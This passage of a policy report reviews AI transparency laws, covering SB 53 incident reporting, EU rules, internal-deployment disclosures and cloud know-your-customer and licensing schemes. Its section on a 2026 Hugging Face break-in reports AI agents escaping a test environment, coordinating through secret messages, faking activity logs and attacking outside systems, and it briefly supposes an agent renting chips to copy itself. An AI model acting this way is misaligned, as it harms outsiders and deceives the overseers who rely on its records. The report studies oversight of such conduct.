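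The court accepted that fighting money laundering was a legitimate aim, but found that opening the register to everyone went further than strictly necessary. Governments had argued that it was hard to define who had a legitimate interest in the data, but the court rejected this as a justification. Officials kept their access, and the court said that journalists and civil society groups working on money laundering do have a legitimate interest. A 2024 EU directive wrote access for such groups into law.

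In the United States, the dispute was over whether the government should collect the information at all. The Corporate Transparency Act of 2021 required many companies to give the Treasury their owners' names, birth dates, home addresses and an identity document. The database was closed to the public, but the Treasury expected about 32.6 million companies to file in the first year, most of them law-abiding small businesses. In March 2025, the Treasury exempted every company formed in the United States, citing the burden on them. Only foreign companies registered to do business in the country still have to report, so a foreign investor can avoid the register by forming a US company.

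Even before the exemption, the act would have revealed little about large AI developers. It excluded companies with more than 20 full-time US employees, over $5 million in US revenue and a physical office in the country, because it targeted shell companies. In AI too, ownership information is more useful for an unknown company renting thousands of chips than for a well-known laboratory.

New York's and Illinois's registers intrude on far fewer people. A company can have at most 20 stakes of 5% or more, so eight companies could have at most 160, plus any sold in the past five years. Many of these owners are founders and professional investors whose stakes are already public knowledge, and neither statute requires their birth dates or home addresses. The loss of privacy is therefore small, but the likely safety benefit is also small.

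Most of that benefit comes from officials' access, not the public's. An investigator can check an owner's name against intelligence or financial records without publishing it. Journalists might recognize a front man whom officials missed, which is a reason to let them apply for access, as the EU now does. Neither state has clearly chosen between these options. New York's office could ask the legislature to exempt owners' names from public records requests while letting other agencies and approved researchers see them. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, an earlier version of that state's law, left the same gap. It exempted incident reports and unredacted audit reports from public records requests, but not disclosure statements.

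## Safety reports and incident reports from developers

Officials cannot judge how dangerous a company's models are from its name and owners, so they depend on developers to report the risks they foresee and the incidents that have already happened. California's SB 53 has required both kinds of report since January 2026. In the summer of 2026, the public learned that AI models had broken into the systems of several outside organizations. These incidents were an early test of the reporting rules, and California's law apparently did not require a report on any of them.

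### What California requires

A large frontier developer's first duty is to publish a safety framework explaining how it assesses catastrophic risks, decides whether its safeguards are adequate, protects unreleased model weights and responds to incidents. The framework must also cover risks from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. According to the law's text in AGORA's database, the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change and the reasons for it within 30 days.

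SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The definition covers only incidents in which the model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, commits a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight, or evades the control of its developer or user.

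When a developer releases a new or substantially modified frontier model, it must publish a transparency report. The report must include basic facts such as the model's release date, intended uses and restrictions. Large frontier developers must also summarize their catastrophic risk assessments and the results, and state the extent to which outside evaluators were involved. The requirement applies only to deployed models, and the law defines deployment as making a model available to a third party, so a model that stays within the company needs no report.

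Large developers send Cal OES a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from models in internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they specify. A company that does few assessments therefore has little to summarize.

Finally, a frontier developer must report any critical safety incident. There are four categories:

- Someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and this results in death or bodily injury.
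- A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
- The developer loses control of a frontier model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. Deception during a test designed to elicit it doesn't count.

The developer must report the incident to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority within 24 hours, which could be the police instead of Cal OES. The shorter deadline covers only events that already count as critical safety incidents, and apart from deception, all of those involve harm that has already happened. If someone steals a model's weights but hasn't yet hurt anyone with them, neither deadline applies.

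An incident report must include the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a "short and plain" description and whether the incident involved internal use. A company could nearly meet these requirements with one sentence saying that on 3 March a model it was using internally escaped its control and operated a laboratory machine, injuring a technician. The company wouldn't have to name the model, explain the cause or describe what it had done to prevent a repeat. It could amend the report if it learned more later, but wouldn't have to.

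SB 53's civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation applies only to large frontier developers. Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the law sets no penalty for those that don't.

An earlier version of the bill was stronger. A September 2025 analysis for a California State Assembly committee lists amendments that limited some incident categories to events that cause actual harm, lowered the maximum penalty from $10 million, and made the reports on internal use confidential. According to ARI, Governor Newsom said the bill "does a little, not enough".

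### New York, Illinois and the EU

The other two state laws follow California's closely but require faster reporting. The EU's code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, sets different deadlines for different harms and calls for much more information.

| Law | What triggers an incident report | Deadline | Contents | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | One of the four categories of critical safety incident | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Date, reasons it qualifies, short description, whether it involved internal use | Cal OES, or another appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
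| New York RAISE Act | Similar to California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | Similar to California | Department of Financial Services, or another appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar to California | 72 hours, or 24 hours for imminent risks | Similar to California | Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security, and Attorney General; another appropriate authority for 24-hour reports |
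| EU AI Act and code of practice | Death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure, a serious cybersecurity breach, or serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 5 for cybersecurity, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Chain of events, root cause and corrective measures, with updates until the case is closed | AI Office |

Suppose the laboratory accident happened on 3 March 2027, the developer discovered it the same day, and the technician was seriously hurt but out of danger. Reports would be due in New York and Illinois by 6 March and in California and the EU by 18 March. The EU would then expect an update at least every four weeks and a final report within 60 days after the developer resolved the problem.

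A report that arrives within three days can help officials respond, but the company may not yet know what happened. A later report is more useful for preventing a repeat. The EU code therefore calls for both an early notice and a later explanation, while California allows 15 days for the first report and requires no follow-up.

The code also requires signatories to send the AI Office a report before putting a model on the EU market. The report must justify why the company considers the remaining risks acceptable. It must also describe how the company has used the model and expects to use it, including in developing and evaluating other models.

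### The Hugging Face break-in

In the summer of 2026, OpenAI tested its models' cybersecurity skills internally. Some of its AI agents, which pursue a goal without step-by-step supervision, got out of the test environment and onto the internet. They broke into part of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Pho (2026), in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks*, reports that the agents were essentially trying to steal the answers to the test. They left each other secret messages on a message board and faked parts of their activity logs. About 1,200 agents found the board, and 700 of them joined the attack.

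A model that OpenAI used internally and did not intend to release was mostly responsible. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI released publicly on 9 July, was also involved.

This was a serious loss of control, but it probably didn't meet any of SB 53's definitions. Jonathan Snow, a deputy director at Cal OES, told a legislative hearing on 10 August that it "did not meet the threshold" for a report. No one is known to have died or been injured, which rules out the categories for loss of control and misuse of weights. Nothing suggests that the damage came close to $1 billion.

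The deception category fits best, because the agents falsified records of their own activity. OpenAI would have trouble relying on the exception for tests, since this test measured hacking skill and was not designed to elicit deception. But the deception must also demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk", and SB 53 gives no method for judging that. OpenAI could argue that the agents acted only to get the answers to a test. A critic could reply that hundreds of agents had escaped, coordinated an attack and hidden evidence of it, and that an early warning of a catastrophe might look much the same. OpenAI has to decide whether the incident meets this standard before it files a report, even though it has an interest in the outcome.

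The law also may not have covered the internal model. SB 53 requires incident reports only about frontier models, and the public doesn't know whether this model was trained with enough computation to qualify.

A Cal OES spokesperson told Mission Local, the San Francisco news site that published Pho's article, that SB 53 isn't meant to require a report each time an AI company has a cybersecurity problem. That limit is sensible when criminals break into an AI company, but it is harder to defend here because the company's own models carried out the attack. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote both SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, believes the earlier bill would have covered the incident.

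The public knows about the break-in mainly because OpenAI disclosed it and let two research organizations, METR and Redwood Research, investigate within limits the company set. The researchers could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had noticed irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to assess how effective the company's safeguards and response had been. Their report could therefore explain much of what the agents did, but not whether OpenAI should have stopped them sooner, which an official would want to know before deciding whether the company could safely continue.

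### Why OpenAI told the EU

OpenAI reported the break-in to the AI Office, but the Institute for Law & AI shows that the duty to report was uncertain under the EU's rules too. OpenAI's report is therefore weak evidence that those rules are much better.

The AI Act requires developers of models with systemic risk to report "serious incidents" without undue delay. It defines these as events that lead, directly or indirectly, to one of four kinds of harm:

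- death or serious harm to someone's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of EU obligations that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment.

Legislators wrote this definition for AI systems, meaning products set up for a particular use. They added rules for the underlying models after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 but never adapted the definition. Read literally, it leaves out many cyberattacks. Hugging Face, for example, does not currently count as critical infrastructure under EU law, and "property" seems to mean physical objects. SB 53 expressly counts intangible property, but only toward its $1 billion threshold.

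The European Commission's guidelines fill the gap by treating serious cybersecurity breaches related to a model as serious incidents. One of their examples is a model that copies its own weights out of a secure environment, which implies that the model can be the attacker as well as the target. The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, also requires reports when a model's involvement leads to a serious breach. Neither document binds the courts, but the institute finds this reading convincing because the duty is meant to tell officials about dangers they couldn't otherwise discover.

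It is also unclear whether the act covers models that a company only uses internally. The act applies mainly to models on the EU market, and OpenAI's internal model was not on that market. GPT-5.6 Sol came out during the incident, before the agents broke into Hugging Face. According to the institute, Sol's involvement is therefore the more natural reason for the reporting duty to apply. OpenAI would then also have had to describe the internal model, because it was the main attacker. If the internal model had acted alone, OpenAI would have had a stronger case for not reporting.

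The law may not have been OpenAI's only reason to report. The company also disclosed the incident publicly, so it had little to gain by keeping it from the AI Office.

In May 2026, OpenAI agents flooded RubyGems, the public software repository, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. OpenAI did not report this to the AI Office, and it has not said whether it reported a breach of an Australian government health portal in June.

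It is hard to know how much the wording of the law contributed to OpenAI's silence about RubyGems. The EU rules don't make clear whether a developer must report a near miss, such as a failed attempt to steal credentials. The AI Office also couldn't enforce the reporting duty until 2 August, so a company that stayed silent in May had less to fear. If OpenAI now reports similar events, weak enforcement will look like the better explanation, but if it doesn't, the definition of a reportable incident probably needs fixing.

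The institute wants the AI Office to state that serious incidents include attacks by models, and near misses that reveal a material increase in systemic risk. It also suggests covering internal models whose actions have a substantial effect in the EU, though it doubts that the current AI Act allows this. It proposes leniency for companies that report everything, as in aviation regulation. Clearer EU rules could also help the United States, because the act lets EU regulators share some of this information with their American counterparts.

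### Proposed changes to SB 53

In *Recommended Amendments to California's AI Incident Reporting Provisions*, the Institute for Law & AI identifies three main defects in SB 53. The reporting thresholds are too high or too uncertain, the reports contain too little information, and officials can share them with too few people.

Its most important proposal is to make certain events reportable as soon as they occur, whether or not they cause harm. These include a model autonomously carrying out a cyberattack or circumventing its developer's controls, unauthorized access to unreleased weights, and disruption of critical infrastructure. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify. Developers would no longer have to decide whether catastrophic risk had "materially increased", and they can usually tell whether their model attacked someone.

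The category of circumventing controls may be too broad. AI agents sometimes get around minor restrictions while doing ordinary tasks, for example by editing a file they were told to leave alone. If every such case counted, a company with thousands of agents might have to file reports every day, and an official could easily overlook a serious one. The state could require prompt reports of attacks on outsiders and accept a monthly summary of minor violations.

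The institute would also let Cal OES add incident categories by regulation, since new kinds of incident can appear faster than the legislature passes laws. The reporting duty would cover all of a frontier developer's general-purpose models, including those still in training and those below 10^26 FLOP. This would keep dangerous models from gradually falling outside the law as training becomes more efficient.

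Developers would also have to report near misses and anything else they consider important for public safety, public health or national security. The institute would require reasonable procedures for detecting incidents, to stop companies from avoiding reports by not looking for problems. SB 53's deadlines start when the developer discovers an incident, so a 15-day deadline is of little use if the developer takes three months to notice. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) mentions agents that worked to hack other companies, in some instances undetected for months.

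The state would gain powers to investigate so that it could get more information from each incident. Cal OES could demand records and testimony from the developer, examine its systems with outside experts and direct it to answer particular questions. The developer would have to preserve evidence for five years. Under these rules, an official could have asked OpenAI what it knew in May, a question the outside researchers had agreed not to investigate.

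Finally, Cal OES could send confidential alerts to other developers with the same weakness. If agents can escape one company's test environment, a similar flaw might let them escape another's. SB 53 currently lets officials share incident reports with other parts of government but not with competitors. An alert could describe the flaw without revealing how capable the AI was, so it would carry little of the risk that public information about capabilities poses in models of AI races.

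Together, these changes address the failures of 2026 better than a shorter deadline would. New York's 72-hour rule would have made no difference to the Hugging Face break-in if the incident didn't have to be reported.

### What developers should report about internal use

The institute would replace the summaries of internal-use assessments with broader quarterly risk reports. Developers would also have to update Cal OES within 24 hours if a risk rose substantially above the level they had last reported.

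SB 53 requires little detail about internal use, and there is no standard form for reporting it. In *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, Charnock, Moreno and colleagues (2026) propose a list of questions for developers to answer. The questions cover models that do "privileged" work inside the company, such as AI research, producing training data or maintaining important infrastructure. They also cover publicly released models that do this work, because these can do just as much damage as unreleased ones if they have access to the company's training systems.

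| Topic | Examples of what to disclose | Why officials would want it | Risk of disclosing it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | Differences from public models, benchmark scores, share of internal computing | Shows how fast AI is advancing inside the company | Reveals strategy and may push competitors to speed up |
| Usage | Tasks, how long models work without human direction, share of training changes that experts review | Indicates how much damage an error could do | Reveals working methods and may attract criticism |
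| Safety measures | Monitoring, attempts to defeat it, results of tests for misaligned behavior | Shows whether the company could catch a dangerous model | May help attackers, or the models themselves, evade safeguards |
| Governance | Prohibited uses, who has access, planned responses to warning signs | Shows who could misuse a model and whether anyone would stop it | May discourage companies from examining their own practices |

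Charnock and colleagues think developers can manage most of these risks by publishing a general summary and giving the details to regulators or trusted outside experts. For example, a company could tell the public that it monitors its agents and tell a regulator which behaviors the monitor misses. Companies could also release some information after a delay, or report the growth in computing power given to internal models without revealing the amount.

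Confidentiality does less to protect a company's reputation with the regulator than with the public. A developer with poor safeguards may fear enforcement more than bad press, which gives it another reason not to test those safeguards. Disclosure could also give a company an excuse for doing too little if a competitor's disclosed practices are worse.

Because answering every question would take time and carry some risk, Charnock and colleagues would start with four:

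- Which worrying behaviors does the company monitor for, and how does it plan to respond?
- How do the capabilities of its internal models differ from those of its public ones?
- What safety measures apply to the internal models?
- What share of changes to the training process does a human expert review, and how?

The first question is especially relevant to the Hugging Face break-in. If OpenAI had told officials in April how it would respond to irregular activity, officials could have compared that plan with what OpenAI did in May. The answer to the last question is a number that officials can track over time. If human review of training changes fell from 90% to 40% in a year, they would know that errors or sabotage by an AI model had become more likely to reach its successors.

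Charnock and colleagues propose a new report every 90 days, or sooner if internal use changes significantly. They prefer this to adding a section to the document published with each public model, because a company might use an internal model for months without releasing anything. If little has changed, the new report could largely confirm the previous one.

The main weakness of Charnock and colleagues' proposal is that outsiders can't easily check developers' answers. They argue that developers have little incentive to mislead, because a written record could embarrass them later. But a false statement about an internal model can embarrass a developer only if someone discovers it's false. Outside inspection makes discovery more likely. In early 2026, METR assessed the risks from the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. But the companies took part voluntarily,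 so one with more to hide could have declined.

### California's response

State officials began investigating even though SB 53 had apparently not required a report. According to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026), the attorney general opened a formal investigation into the Hugging Face break-in in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September.

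A subpoena can get far more information than an incident report, and the company has to answer it. But the attorney general could use one only because he already knew about the break-in. If OpenAI had said nothing, he would have had to learn about it from Hugging Face, a journalist or an employee, as happens under most laws without a reporting duty.

On 18 September, Newsom signed Executive Order N-9-26, directing the state's Government Operations Agency to consult Cal OES and outside experts and recommend changes to the law by 16 November. He asked for advice on widening the definition of a critical safety incident to include a range of loss-of-control incidents, including those reported in 2026. He also asked for advice on a "kill switch" for frontier models and on independent checks of developers' frameworks and risk assessments, some by auditors stationed inside the companies.

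The recommendations came out on 18 November. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) summarizes them as wider incident reporting, state safety standards, and independent testing throughout a model's training and use. Companies would have to develop verified plans for containing and shutting down their models. The state could order an immediate shutdown in an emergency, and could limit the use of AI to design its own successors without human input.

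These proposals go well beyond disclosure. The power to order a shutdown would give an official who learns of a dangerous model a clear way to stop it. This would make incident reports more useful, but it would also give companies a stronger reason not to file them. A developer that expects a report to lead to a shutdown may interpret an unclear definition as narrowly as it can, so clear categories of reportable events would matter even more.

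The recommendations aren't yet law. Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) reports that Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation when he takes office in January. For now, SB 53's original definitions apply.

### Who will read the reports

Cal OES mostly prepares for and responds to disasters such as earthquakes and wildfires. Its experience could help in an emergency caused by AI, but evaluating a risk assessment for a frontier model takes different skills. Nebhnani's *Is this the Ceiling or the Beginning?* quotes David Evan Harris of the California Initiative for Technology and Democracy, who says how well SB 53 works will depend on whether Cal OES and two other state departments can evaluate the reports they receive.

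The number of reports is manageable for now. If the law covers five to eight companies and each sends four summaries a year, Cal OES will receive 20 to 32 a year, and two or three specialists could read them all carefully. Under wider rules, if eight companies each reported one near miss a week, the office would receive about 400 more reports a year and would need a way to find the urgent ones. Singer, Ziosi and colleagues list this kind of sorting among the choices that will shape how California manages AI risks for years.

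Finding suitable staff may be harder than paying for a few more positions. Michael Chen, a contributor to their report, has since joined Cal OES, which suggests the office is hiring people who know the field. Two other contributors have gone to Anthropic and OpenAI, which can generally pay far more than a state agency. New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the cost of running the states' programs, but SB 53 includes no such fee.

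The Reason Foundation's *California’s AI law works by staying narrow* warns that the quarterly summaries of risks from internal use could become a formality unless Cal OES analyzes them and shares what it learns. SB 53 lets officials share incident reports, but according to the Institute for Law & AI, it doesn't authorize them to share these summaries. An official who noticed the same weakness in two companies' summaries might be unable to warn a third company.

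Outsiders have few ways to tell whether the system is working. At the August hearing, Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said it was unclear "if anyone is actually complying with SB 53", according to Mission Local. Cal OES must produce annual reports on critical safety incidents from January 2027, but they will cover only incidents that it has reviewed and that meet the law's definition. The first report could be almost empty, even though the governor's office counts dozens of recent incidents in which models escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in outside systems. Cal OES could make the report more informative by also stating how many quarterly summaries it received, how many it reviewed and how often it asked a developer for more information.

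## Cloud companies reporting on their customers

California learns about most incidents only if the developer reports them, so a company that trains a powerful model in secret can also keep quiet about what goes wrong. But unless it owns thousands of advanced chips, it has to rent them from a cloud company, which will notice such a large customer. Several proposals would therefore require cloud companies to check who their customers are, and some would also require them to tell the government. These know-your-customer (KYC) rules are named after the rules that require banks to verify their customers' identities and report suspicious activity.

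### Why a cloud company would notice

Training a frontier model takes thousands of chips working together for weeks or months. Most developers can't practically build data centers for this, so they rent computing power (Egan and Heim, 2023, *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*). Few companies can supply it at this scale. Amazon, Microsoft and Google had about two-thirds of the roughly $180 billion market for rented computing infrastructure (Allison and Triolo, 2024, *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud*). A rule covering a few suppliers could therefore reach many developers.

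Providers also have much of the relevant information already. They bill by the chip-hour, so they can estimate how much computation a customer has used without looking at its code or data. Customers who want thousands of chips usually negotiate with a sales team, so the provider often knows about the order before training starts. The provider can also cut off a customer at any time, whereas a manufacturer can't take back a chip it has sold.

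However, the provider has a conflict of interest. A customer training a frontier model may be worth over $100 million to it, and the largest providers have invested in leading developers: Amazon and Google in Anthropic, and Microsoft in OpenAI.

### Egan and Heim's proposal

Egan and Heim wanted the US government to require KYC checks only for customers who use enough computation to train a frontier model. The scheme would work in five steps:

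1. The government sets a threshold, initially about the amount of computation used to train GPT-4, and reviews it regularly. Providers track each customer's total and could set warnings at 50% and 80% of the threshold.
2. Before a customer crosses the threshold, the provider checks its identity. It might ask for proof of incorporation and the names of directors, as well as each beneficial owner's birth date, nationality, home address and government identification number. It also asks what the computation is for.
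3. The provider keeps records of what it supplied or refused, and watches for use that doesn't fit the stated purpose.
4. If the customer matches a "high-risk" profile defined by the government, the provider reports it. Warning signs could include unclear funding, strong links to a country of concern, or a request for far more computation than today's leading models need.
5. The provider refuses service when the rules require it. A customer that reaches the threshold without completing the checks loses access, and the government can order a provider to stop serving a customer that breaks the rules.

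Most large customers wouldn't appear in a report to the government, because the provider would keep their records itself. The identity check is still intrusive for the people it covers. New York's register of developers, by contrast, doesn't require owners' home addresses or identification numbers.

Egan and Heim expected the scheme to help officials notice sudden advances in AI and identify which companies to talk to about risks. It could also allow narrower export controls, because officials could block particular customers instead of banning all cloud sales to a country. If the government later adopted safety standards, providers could refuse to serve developers that didn't meet them.

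The scheme would mainly help officials find developers they don't know about, and would do little to reveal accidents. A compute provider watching OpenAI during the Hugging Face break-in would probably have seen only a very large customer using many chips, as usual. Egan and Heim also acknowledge that some dangerous models, such as specialized ones that could help design biochemical weapons, need too little computation to reach the threshold.

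### How many customers a threshold would cover

The burden of such a scheme depends heavily on the threshold. Suppose each chip performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations per second, roughly 40% of the maximum speed of an Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. A training run of 10^26 FLOP then takes about 69 million chip-hours. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the run would cost about $140 million.

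| Threshold | Chip-hours | Time on 10,000 chips | Rental cost | Most runs that a million chips could complete in a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 FLOP | 69 million | 290 days | $140 million | 126 |
| 10^25 FLOP | 6.9 million | 29 days | $14 million | 1,260 |
| 10^24 FLOP | 690,000 | 2.9 days | $1.4 million | 12,600 |
| 10^23 FLOP | 69,000 | 7 hours | $140,000 | 126,000 |

The last column is an upper limit, reached only if the chips spend all their time on runs of exactly that size. Cutting the threshold to a tenth raises the limit tenfold.

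At the highest thresholds, the actual number of runs probably rises more slowly as the threshold falls. The 2028 projections in *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* imply that lowering the threshold from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP would only about double the number of models covered. Egan and Heim likewise expected most customers to use either far more computation than the threshold or far less. At a threshold of 10^23 FLOP, however, a provider would have to check many universities and ordinary businesses, because a run of that size costs about as much as a modest research grant.

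### The Commerce Department's 2024 proposal

In January 2024, the US Commerce Department proposed a much broader rule than Egan and Heim's scheme. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Taking Additional Steps To Address the National Emergency* (2024) combined two programs. One required identity checks to stop foreign hackers from renting US servers, and came from President Trump's January 2021 order. The other required reports on AI training and came from President Biden's 2023 order.

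The identity checks had no computing threshold. They covered almost any rented computing service, including free trials. Providers would have had to collect at least the following from each customer:

- name and address
- means and source of payment
- email addresses and telephone numbers
- the internet protocol (IP) addresses used to access or manage the account.

Providers had to collect these details from everyone who applied for an account, including Americans, partly to work out who was foreign. They then had to verify the identities of foreign customers and foreign beneficial owners (people who owned at least 25% of a customer or substantially controlled it). If a Canadian and an American each rented a small server for a hobby website, both would have had to provide the same data, but the provider would have had to verify only the Canadian's identity. The bureau left out national identification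 numbers because it considered them unnecessary and too burdensome to verify. It also asked whether providers should have to delete data about accounts that only Americans used.

The AI reports would have affected far fewer people. A provider would have had to report when it knew that a deal with a foreign customer could result in the training of a large AI model with capabilities that "could be used in malicious cyber-enabled activity". According to Allison and Triolo, the report would have included the expected computation, the start and completion dates, and information about the model. It would also have covered the customer's cybersecurity practices and any breaches that might have exposed the model's weights. If officials found a concrete threat, they could have ordered the provider to close the account or not to open one.

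### Asking a provider to judge a model

A cloud company is poorly placed to decide whether a customer's model could help hackers. The bureau's definition of malicious uses included tricking people into revealing information, finding software vulnerabilities and spreading disinformation. Almost any capable language model can write a deceptive email, so the definition, read literally, would cover nearly all of them. The company might also have to decide before training began, when even the developer wouldn't know exactly what the model could do.

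A provider couldn't have avoided this problem by not asking questions. Gibson Dunn's *U.S. Commerce Department Poised to Dramatically Expand Compliance Requirements* explains that "knowledge" included awareness that something was highly probable, which officials could infer from willful blindness. A cautious provider would probably have reported every large foreign customer, making the worrying ones harder to find.

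The bureau planned to narrow the definition by publishing technical conditions for the models it covered, possibly including a compute threshold. Providers can measure computation much more reliably than they can predict whether a model will be dangerous. But officials mainly learn from a report based on computation that a foreign customer is using many chips. They may be able to infer from usage patterns whether the customer is training a model, but not what the model will be able to do.

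Allison and Triolo note that providers would probably have had to rely on what customers told them about safety tests or past security breaches. Such reports have the same main weakness as developers' own, because the cloud company can't easily check the claims it passes on.

### What happened to the proposal

The department accepted comments until 29 April 2024 and hoped to issue a final rule by the end of that year, but it doesn't appear to have done so. In March 2025, AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)* still listed the rule as proposed. By then, President Trump had rescinded the 2023 order that called for the AI reports, but not his own 2021 order that called for the identity checks. So there is no evidence of how well either program would have worked.

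California came close to adopting a narrower version. The vetoed SB 1047 would have required operators of computing clusters capable of at least 10^20 operations per second to check any customer using enough computing power to train a model covered by the bill. Covered models were initially those that took more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million to train. The checks would have applied equally to American and foreign customers.

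The operator would have collected the customer's identity, business purpose, payment details, email address and telephone number, and kept records of the IP addresses the customer used. It would only have had to assess whether the customer intended to train a covered model, which is far easier than assessing whether the model could be misused. The operator would also have needed to be able to shut down the customer's computing resources promptly.

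SB 1047 would have required operators to keep customer records for seven years and give them to the attorney general on request, but not to report on customers routinely. Corporate customers could have provided company contact details instead of an individual's. These rules would have protected privacy better than the federal proposal but given officials less warning, because they would have needed a reason to request the records. SB 53 dropped the customer checks.

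### How a developer could avoid a report

The simplest way to avoid a reporting threshold is to split the work between providers. A developer that needs 10^26 FLOP could rent half from each of two providers, and neither would see a customer above the threshold. Egan and Heim compare this to bank customers who break up large cash transactions to avoid a report.

Splitting a training run is harder than splitting a bank deposit, because training works best when fast connections link all the chips. But a developer could do the main training run with one provider and then reinforcement learning with another. Providers could catch this by comparing customer lists, though US antitrust law may restrict such cooperation between competitors. Egan and Heim suggest official guidance on what providers may share, and cryptographic methods that identify shared customers without revealing the rest of each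 list.

A developer could also rent chips through shell companies. Egan and Heim hoped the new US register of beneficial owners would make this harder, but the register no longer covers companies formed in the United States. If a foreign laboratory rents through a US shell company, the provider can still ask who the owners are but has lost a potentially useful way to check the answer.

Overseas subsidiaries create a similar problem for export controls. Quartz (2026) describes concerns that Chinese AI companies may have used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to obtain advanced Nvidia chips without the required licenses. In May 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security confirmed that the license requirement applies to these subsidiaries wherever they operate, according to *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements extend to D:5 and Macau-headquartered entities* (2026).

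The 2024 proposal also didn't treat a US provider's foreign subsidiary as a US provider, so a customer might have avoided the rule by signing a contract with the subsidiary, unless the subsidiary counted as a reseller. Or the customer could have chosen a cloud company with no US parent.

The largest gap is for developers that own their chips. Google, Meta and xAI train models in their own data centers, so no outside provider can report on them. Egan and Heim suggested extending the scheme to companies' internal computing. The gap matters less for well-known developers because state laws already require them to report. An unknown developer would have to buy its chips, and 10,000 chips at an assumed $30,000 each would cost $300 million. The seller would notice an order that large, so a reporting rule for chip sales could fill part of the gap.

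More efficient training lets developers stay below the threshold without hiding anything. If the computation needed for a given level of capability halved every year, a capability that took 10^26 FLOP to reach in 2026 would take about 6 × 10^24 in 2030. Officials could lower the threshold to compensate, but then providers would have to check many more harmless customers.

Egan and Heim also consider that a customer might be an AI agent trying to rent chips, for example to run copies of itself. They want providers to make sure every customer is a legitimate legal entity. However, running a copy of a model takes far less computation than training it, so the agent could stay well below a frontier threshold. This is one argument for at least a basic identity check on smaller customers, though an agent that could steal credentials might pass it.

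### A license instead of a report

The United States has since chosen a stricter approach for Chinese companies. Export controls prevented them from buying the most advanced chips without a license, but they could still rent the same chips in another country. The Bureau of Industry and Security had concluded in 2009, and reaffirmed in 2014, that export rules did not cover providing computing power over a network, according to the law firm Wiley in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

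The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires a license to supply advanced chips to a data center if the supplier knows the data center will provide significant computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. If a data center starts serving such companies after buying its chips, its owner or operator needs a license. The rule exempts commercial recommendation systems, such as those of online shops.

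"Significant" means more than 12 million units of total processing performance, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). This measure multiplies a chip's maximum speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the number of bits in each operation. An H100 scores about 15,800, so the threshold is roughly 760 H100s. At the speed assumed in the table above, they would need more than ten years to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP. The licensing rule therefore covers much smaller customers than a reporting scheme for frontier models would.

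The rule also makes it harder to split the work across data centers, because those that share resources as a single network count together. A customer could still try to use several unconnected data centers. Data centers already serving covered customers above the threshold have until 17 February 2027 to get a license to continue.

A reporting rule lets the sale go ahead, and nothing changes unless officials act on the report afterward. A licensing rule depends much less on officials reacting in time, because the supplier can't legally go ahead until they give permission.

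Licensing also doesn't require the provider to judge what a model could do, only to find out who controls the customer and how much computing power the customer will get. But the rule doesn't distinguish careful developers from reckless ones. A Chinese company training a harmless medical model may need a license, while a reckless laboratory in California doesn't. The rule serves national security by limiting who can build powerful AI, but it affects accidents much less directly.

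A licensing rule can still produce a lot of disclosure. Data centers and chip exporters must investigate whether anyone in the listed countries directly or indirectly owns or controls their customers. The November rule also requires licenses for advanced chips sent to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Companies with US headquarters are exempt only if monthly reports are filed, according to *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* (Stan, 2026).

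A separate rule from January 2026 allows some chip sales to China case by case and keeps customer reporting as a condition for getting a license. Exporters must certify that they have KYC and remote-access safeguards, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS revises license review policy for advanced computing commodities* (2026). Policy Risk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached* reports that they must also give the bureau lists of intended remote users with ties to China, Russia or six other places.

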